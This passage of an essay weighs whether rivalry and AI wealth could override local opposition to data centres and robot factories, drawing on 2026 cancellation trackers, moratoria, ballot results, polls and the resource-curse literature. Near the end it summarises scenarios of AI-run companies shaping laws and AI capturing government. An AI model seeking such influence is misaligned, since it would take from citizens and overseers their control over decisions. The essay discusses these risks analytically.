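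But neither the United States nor China has dropped its rules to win. American regulators have proposed simplifying air permits, but Congress still had no deal on wider permitting reform in late July. In July, China introduced rules for AI services that imitate people, and the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of the country's largest technology companies were withdrawing products as a result. Both governments talk about a race and keep regulating, roughly as one would expect if competitive pressure were real but not yet urgent.

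### Shorter delays, chosen projects and a general waiver

Writers who use the race argument often switch between three claims: that rivalry shortens delays, that it removes them for projects a government has chosen, and that it removes them everywhere. Very fast growth over many doublings would require something close to the third claim, which is the strongest.

There is good evidence that pressure from a hostile state can shorten delays. In 2022, along with the law on gas terminals, Germany declared renewable energy to be in the overriding public interest, which gave it priority when officials weighed it against other concerns. Authorities approved about 14 gigawatts of onshore wind power in 2024, roughly three times as much as in 2022. Both climate policy and pressure from Russia contributed to the increase. Even so, a throughput limit rose substantially within two years, in a country known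 for slow planning. The pressure has to bear on the thing being built, however, since rivalry in general did not help the American reactors.

The claim about chosen projects also has decent support, mainly from Wilhelmshaven and the wartime pipelines. In these cases the threat was immediate, the legislature agreed, and the government knew what it wanted to build and where. The MX shelters lacked at least the immediate threat. A few large AI data centres or a first robot factory on an old industrial site could plausibly get the same treatment as the gas terminals, particularly after an alarming event.

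Even then, people may resist the later projects more than the first. The German government planned another gas terminal off the island of Rügen, but local opposition forced it to move the site to a nearby port. The terminal began operating in 2024, after the worst of the gas crisis had passed.

There is almost no support for the claim that rivalry removes delays everywhere. SuedLink, a power line of about 700 kilometres meant to bring wind power from the north of Germany to the south, is still unfinished despite the country's crisis. The operators originally planned to open it in 2022 and now expect to do so at the end of 2028. The line affects far more communities than a jetty does, and an industrial explosion would need many such lines.

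The United States came closest to a general waiver of approvals during the Second World War, but mobilisation removed only some approvals and added a new one. In April 1942, to save steel and labour for the war, the government banned non-essential construction above a small cost limit unless the builder got federal permission. A government rushing to build robots could easily add a similar approval while machine tools and transformers were scarce.

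Binder argues that if one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighboring one. If so, growth doesn't need a waiver everywhere. This may well be right for factories, but it works less well for power lines, which have to cross the places in between, and for mines, which have to be where the ore is.

A government also can't keep choosing projects one at a time if the economy doubles every year. Germany's law could list its terminals by name because there were only about a dozen. If the number of new projects doubled every year from there, the government would have to approve more than 12,000 in the tenth year. By then it would need a general rule that legislators, courts and residents would accept.

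## Whether opposition grows or fades as AI gains economic weight

Residents could become more or less willing to accept such a rule as AI becomes a larger part of the economy. In the United States, opposition to data centres has so far grown along with spending on AI.

One hypothesis is that opposition will keep growing because its causes grow with the industry. Data centres increase demand for electricity, and utilities often spread the cost of new power lines across all their customers. Fortune (2026) quotes a resident who complained that consumers, not developers, pay for these improvements. Data centres also take up farmland and use water. If AI replaces many workers, people who live far from any data centre will also have a reason to oppose them. Distrust of AI companies makes these complaints harder to settle, because residents who don't believe a company's promises won't concede much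 in return for them.

The other hypothesis is that opposition will fade as AI brings in more money. Data centres and factories could fund schools or allow lower taxes, and developers could compensate neighbours directly. Richer AI companies could also spend more on lobbying, and a town that lives off AI income might defend the industry the way mining towns defend their mines. Or citizens could keep objecting but lose the power to stop anything, because the government no longer needs their work or their taxes.

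Opponents could lose that power without changing their minds. Polls would not detect the loss because they only measure whether people still object, so the evidence would have to come from whether those objections still affect decisions about actual projects.

### Counting the projects that opponents stop

Three organisations publish counts of American data centre projects that met local opposition. Heatmap Pro, a research service of the news site Heatmap, counts only cancelled projects, which it finds through public officials, regulatory filings and local media. Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) reports at least 20 cancellations in the first three months of the year, a record at the time. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) covers January to September and reports that about half of the projects that met a local backlash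 in 2026 were cancelled. It adds that the dollar total is probably too low because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their planned investment.

Data Center Watch, a project of the firm 10a Labs, counts delayed projects as well as blocked ones, so its totals aren't directly comparable with Heatmap's. Its *Q1 2026* report lists at least 75 such projects for the quarter, worth about $130 billion. That is close to the total value for all of 2025 given in PYMNTS's *Community Resistance Emerges as Major Obstacle to US Data Center Expansion*.

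The third tracker, Relae, found that opponents stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and blocked four through zoning bans, and that developers withdrew the other five.

| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heatmap Pro | Cancelled after local opposition | January–March 2026 | At least 20 projects, $41.7 billion |
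| Heatmap Pro | The same | July–September 2026 | About $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | The same | January–September 2026 | At least $260 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed by local opposition | All of 2025 | About $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | The same | January–March 2026 | At least 75 projects, about $130 billion |
| Relae | Stopped by local opposition | July–September 2026 | 16 projects, $64 billion |

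All three trackers point to more disruption in 2026 than in 2025, but the trend within the year is less clear. Subtracting Heatmap's first- and third-quarter figures from its total leaves roughly $88 billion for the second quarter, which suggests a steady rise. Data Center Watch's figures, however, seem to have fallen. Headlines about its second-quarter report, reproduced in *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026), put the disrupted projects at $68 billion, about half the first-quarter figure.

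A few very large projects can change these totals a lot. Project Jarvis, in Florida, made up almost a third of Heatmap's first-quarter figure. It would have used up to 1 gigawatt of electricity and brought in up to $13.5 billion of investment. The developers promised to build their own water facilities and to set the buildings so far back that drivers couldn't see them. They still lost a planning vote, and they withdrew their application in February after the state's governor proposed regulating AI.

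Meanwhile, Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, reports record data centre construction in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4 per cent of capacity in the main markets vacant. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expects to open 38 gigawatts by 2027.

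These reports conflict less than they appear to. Bans mostly affect future projects, and they stopped only four of the 16 projects in Relae's count. The data centres under construction today got approval before most of the backlash. Since a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, the cancellations of 2026 would reduce openings mainly from 2027 on.

Opponents don't cause every delay. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could open late, partly because they lack power and grid equipment. Some cancelled projects may simply move to another county.

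### From county bans to statewide pauses

No American state had a moratorium on data centres in March 2026, although lawmakers in at least 11 had proposed one, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). In August 2025, St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year ban on new data centres, and three counties in Indiana also suspended them that year. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners rejected a proposed ban after a state senator threatened legal action and told them counties had no authority to impose one.

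Maine's legislature passed an 18-month moratorium on large data centres, which would have been the first by a state, but the governor vetoed it in April (Casper, 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

On 14 July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered a one-year moratorium on data centres that use 50 megawatts or more. The state's environmental agency will not issue discretionary permits for them unless it had already judged the application complete. Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that more than 12 gigawatts of very large electricity users were waiting to connect to the state's grid in May. Legislators want to go further, with a bill that starts at 20 megawatts, sets separate electricity rates for data centres and requires operators to invest in the communities around them. *New York Lawmakers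 Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was on its way to Hochul's desk in early December.

In the summer of 2026, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered a statewide pause on grid connections for data centres and an audit of projects. KUT News (August 2026), in *Gov. Abbott has ordered a "pause" on data center approvals. Will it make a difference?*, questioned how much this would change. The pause is much narrower than a ban on building. It doesn't necessarily stop developers from seeking zoning approval or preparing sites. A data centre with its own gas plant can also run without the grid, if the developer can get turbines. For developers who need the grid, the pause works like PJM's earlier freeze on new requests.

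Even so, Texas changed direction quickly. Early in the year a state senator threatened a county over a temporary ban, and by August the governor had ordered a statewide pause.

The data centre operator Digital Realty told Reuters that the New York moratorium will probably push investment into other states. But other places are increasingly passing restrictions before anyone asks to build there. Data Center Watch gives the example of Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres until 2031 to protect its water supply, also without a specific proposal to build one. If this continues, developers will find it harder to move a refused project to a neighbouring area, and refusals that used to delay projects will start to block them entirely.

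### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in ten states favoured new limits in 40 of 41 local measures on data centres, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers counted a few more measures but found the same pattern. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected a rule requiring public hearings on large industrial projects.

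Many of the other measures that voters approved are limited, although Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) describes them all as bans or as halts to every planned facility. The most common type caps a data centre's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, and some restrictions last only 180 days. State law also often protects approvals that developers already hold. But some measures are severe. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard voted about three to one for outright bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. A Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

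Across all the measures, 77 per cent of voters sided against data centres. That figure doesn't measure national opinion, because data centres mostly get on the ballot where somebody has organised against them, and citizens' initiatives produced more than half of the measures. But it does show that campaign money achieved little in these places. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. Even at a tenth of that ratio, the companies would have far outspent their opponents.

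Money might influence legislatures more than voters, but companies in the industry may not always lobby for the same policies. National Law Review points out that limits on new data centres protect existing ones from competition and could let their owners charge higher rents. A company that already has all the sites it needs would then have less reason to fight a moratorium than one still looking for land.

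The effect on candidates is harder to judge. In Texas, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa beat Abbott after promising a complete pause on data centre projects. Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) cites an estimate by the data firm Cleanview that her pause could affect up to 88.4 gigawatts of planned capacity, depending on how she carries it out. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

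Heatmap nevertheless thinks the issue probably flipped few votes, since people can call data centres a major factor even if they already planned to vote against the candidate. This may not matter much for construction, because a governor who promised a pause and won has a reason to order one, whatever decided the election.

### Polls on AI and polls on data centres

People can use AI every day and still object to a data centre near their home, so polls about AI in general are a poor guide to local opposition. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

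| Date of survey | Adults surveyed | More concerned | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 10% |

Concern about AI jumped in the months after ChatGPT's release, then stayed level for two years while far more people began to use AI. On average, using it doesn't seem to have reassured people or alarmed them further.

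Opinion on nearby data centres changed later and by more. In August 2026, Heatmap Pro and the pollster Embold Research found that 75 per cent of Americans would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier, they were roughly split, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

Other polls from 2026 also find majorities against local data centres, but their questions differ, so comparing them can't show a trend. In a Pew survey, six in ten adults said they wouldn't be comfortable with a new data centre in their area. In a poll of Ohio adults by Ohio Northern University, released in October, 55 per cent opposed data centre construction in their communities and 57 per cent supported legal restrictions and caps on power demand. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) reports both results. In a Reuters/Ipsos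 poll from around July, only one in three Americans approved of the fast pace of construction.

The timing of the backlash fits electricity bills better than fear of AI. If fear were the main cause, we might expect general concern to have risen along with the backlash. Jamil Davis, an organiser in northern Florida, also supports this explanation, telling Mother Jones that people bring up utility bills and data centres almost every time he knocks on a door. But the Pew figures in the table end in June 2025, before most of the backlash, so growing fear of AI could still have contributed later.

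The distinction matters for the future because companies can do something about bills, while a data centre developer would find it much harder to address people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. If companies paid for all the power stations and lines they needed, one of the main complaints would be much weaker. The Trump administration has already had technology companies, governors and utilities sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" meant to make data centres pay for their own power needs. Tom's Hardware judges that it came too late to change voters' minds. People may also want to see the effect on their bills before they give anyone credit for a pledge.

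### What gas wells and wind turbines did to local opinion

Earlier industries can show whether local income reduces opposition. Shale gas is a good test because it brought some American communities a lot of money very quickly. Drillers extract the gas by fracking, which breaks up underground rock with high-pressure water, sand and chemicals. *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Hydraulic Fracturing* (Bartik, Currie and colleagues, 2019) found that fracking raised local incomes, employment and house prices but also made places less pleasant to live in. The paper estimates the net benefit at about $2,500 a year for the average household, though it ranged from roughly nothing to more than $10,000 across ten regions.

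Income on this scale didn't always win people over. Denton, Texas, had more than 200 gas wells within its limits when 59 per cent of its voters banned fracking in November 2014. About six months later, the state passed a law that took away cities' power to ban it. The state earned taxes from gas wells all over Texas, while Denton's residents had to live beside the ones in their city. So gas income may have reduced opposition mainly at the level of government that collected it.

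Data centres have so far affected Texas politics differently, since the state government itself imposed the pause. One likely reason is that a gas well bothers mostly its neighbours, whereas everyone on the grid may worry about paying for a data centre's electricity. Costs spread across the state give opponents allies in the legislature that Denton didn't have.

In Britain, promises of money did little to win support for fracking. In 2013 the shale industry offered communities £100,000 for each exploratory well site that it fracked, plus 1 per cent of revenue from successful ones. At the end of that year, a government survey of about 2,000 adults found 27 per cent in favour of extracting shale gas and 21 per cent against. By March 2019, about 12 per cent were in favour and 40 per cent against. The government stopped fracking that November after it caused earth tremors. Since the industry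 never got beyond a few test wells, hardly anyone received much money, and we can't tell whether regular payments would have worked better.

There is more evidence on people who already live near an unpopular kind of project. For *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (2019), Hoen, Firestone and colleagues surveyed about 1,700 Americans living within five miles of a wind turbine. They found that 57 per cent viewed it positively and only 8 per cent negatively. People who had received compensation tended to be more positive, as did those who moved in after the turbines went up. These results partly reflect selection, because the survey couldn't include wind farms that opponents had stopped, and people who hated the idea of a turbine could buy a house elsewhere. Still, the survey suggests that opposition can be strongest before construction, when people have to imagine the result.

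Overriding local objections can turn voters against the government. In 2009, Ontario took most of the power to decide on wind farms away from its municipalities. In *Electoral Backlash against Climate Policy*, Stokes (2016) found that the governing party then lost 4 to 10 per cent of the vote in areas within about three kilometres of a turbine. A national waiver for robot factories could provoke the same reaction in many more places, and the next government might withdraw the waiver.

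AI companies could afford to pay more than gas drillers or wind farms did. If the developers of Project Jarvis had offered 1 per cent of their planned investment each year, they would have paid out $135 million a year. That would be $1,350 for each household in a county of 100,000 households, or $135,000 each if it all went to the thousand households nearest the site.

But the price of consent might also rise. People tend to care more about quiet and open space as they get richer, so a payment that would persuade someone on an average wage might not persuade someone who had become rich from AI shares. In an economy that doubled every year, companies could offer more each year but would also need consent for twice as many sites.

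### Governments that don't need their citizens

Fast growth could also reduce citizens' political power without changing their opinions. Economists and political scientists have long argued that governments with a lot of oil can ignore their people. A government funded by taxes on wages needs citizens to work and cooperate, so they can demand a say in return. Oil revenue lets a government buy support with cheap fuel and public jobs, and pay for a strong police force. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic.

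*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this argument to AI. Most U.S. federal revenue comes from taxes on individual incomes and payrolls. If AI did most of the work, the government would have to collect much of that money from AI companies instead, and would have more reason to listen to them than to residents who opposed a factory nearby.

The best objection is that oil may not have made those countries undemocratic. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over much longer periods, some of them back to 1800, and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely on oil and minerals. Many oil states were autocracies before they found oil, while Norway was already a democracy and has remained one. On this evidence, a country with strong courts and elections might keep them as it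 gets rich from AI.

That reassures me less about AI than about oil, because even an oil state needs people to serve as soldiers, police officers and civil servants. If AI could fill those jobs too, rulers would depend on their citizens less than in any country Haber and Menaldo studied.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence without anyone planning a takeover. It holds that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, the pressure to serve human interests weakens, and a loss of human influence in one area can cause losses in another. For instance, AI-run companies could use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and the new laws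 could help them grow. Countries and companies that tried to keep people in charge might fall behind those that didn't.

A good reply is that people would have AI too. If AI systems did what their users wanted, voters could use them to understand proposed laws, notice early that they were losing influence, and organise against it while they still had the vote. The process is supposed to be gradual, so they would have time to react. The backlash against data centres partly supports this reply, because voters restricted something they disliked even though the other side apparently had far more money. But they restricted buildings in their own towns and did nothing about the spread of AI through workplaces and government offices, which, on Kulveit and colleagues' account, is what would reduce their bargaining power.

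A county's right to refuse a rezoning request comes from state law, not from its residents having jobs. The right could therefore survive a collapse in the value of human labour, but only for as long as the state kept that law. Texas took away Denton voters' power over gas wells within months, even though human labour was as valuable as ever.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how a government might take such powers away for AI. Under pressure from foreign rivals and desperate for growth, policymakers create a separate legal and regulatory sphere for the industry. AI companies then absorb much of the energy and transport sectors and become powerful enough to influence the rules. Once AI and robots can replace workers, elites have no reason to keep up public education or support a basic income. The separate sphere would amount to a permanent waiver of building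 rules, and Carvalho gives politicians believable motives for granting it.

However, he presents this as an unlikely extreme that depends partly on a few companies staying far ahead of their competitors. He also expects no growth takeoff in this scenario and thinks output could shrink dramatically. Removing the public's power to object would therefore not guarantee explosive growth, even if it also removed the need for permits.

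Timing would limit all of these mechanisms. Governments will still need human workers and taxpayers when companies apply to build the first large robot factories, because the workers would become unnecessary only after those factories were built. In AI 2027's race ending, AI has captured government by the time the robot economy needs land where people live. Without a software explosion to give AI that kind of influence first, companies would need the most cooperation from the public while the public could still refuse it.

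### Data centres as a guide to an AI economy

The backlash of 2026 is against an industry that provides very few people with an income. Most Americans who use AI could use it just as easily if the nearest data centre were in another state, so they lose little by refusing one nearby. They might think differently if refusing meant losing a large yearly payment, or if robot factories had made medicines and houses much cheaper. No poll can measure this yet, because people are bad at predicting how they would feel in circumstances they have never experienced.

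The political effect of job losses is just as hard to extrapolate. Millions of people who lost their jobs to AI could become its fiercest opponents. They could also come to rely on public payments funded by taxes on AI companies, and vote for whatever kept the payments coming. We can't judge from today's elections which effect would be stronger, because AI hasn't yet put people out of work on anything like that scale.

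The rise in opposition is also recent and mostly American, and it has coincided with rising electricity prices. If new power stations brought prices down, opposition might fall even if AI kept growing. But robot factories would bring more noise and traffic than data centres, and a shortage of sites could push them closer to people's homes.

Loudoun County, Virginia, is probably the closest thing to a community that depends on AI for its income. It has the world's largest concentration of data centres, which provide more than a third of the county government's general fund revenue and have helped it lower the tax rate on homes. In March 2025 the county's elected supervisors nevertheless ended automatic approval for new data centres where zoning had allowed it, so each one now needs a public hearing and a vote. The county has kept its existing data centres and the taxes they pay, and its residents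 still earn their own living, mostly in well-paid jobs, so they can afford to turn down more data centres.
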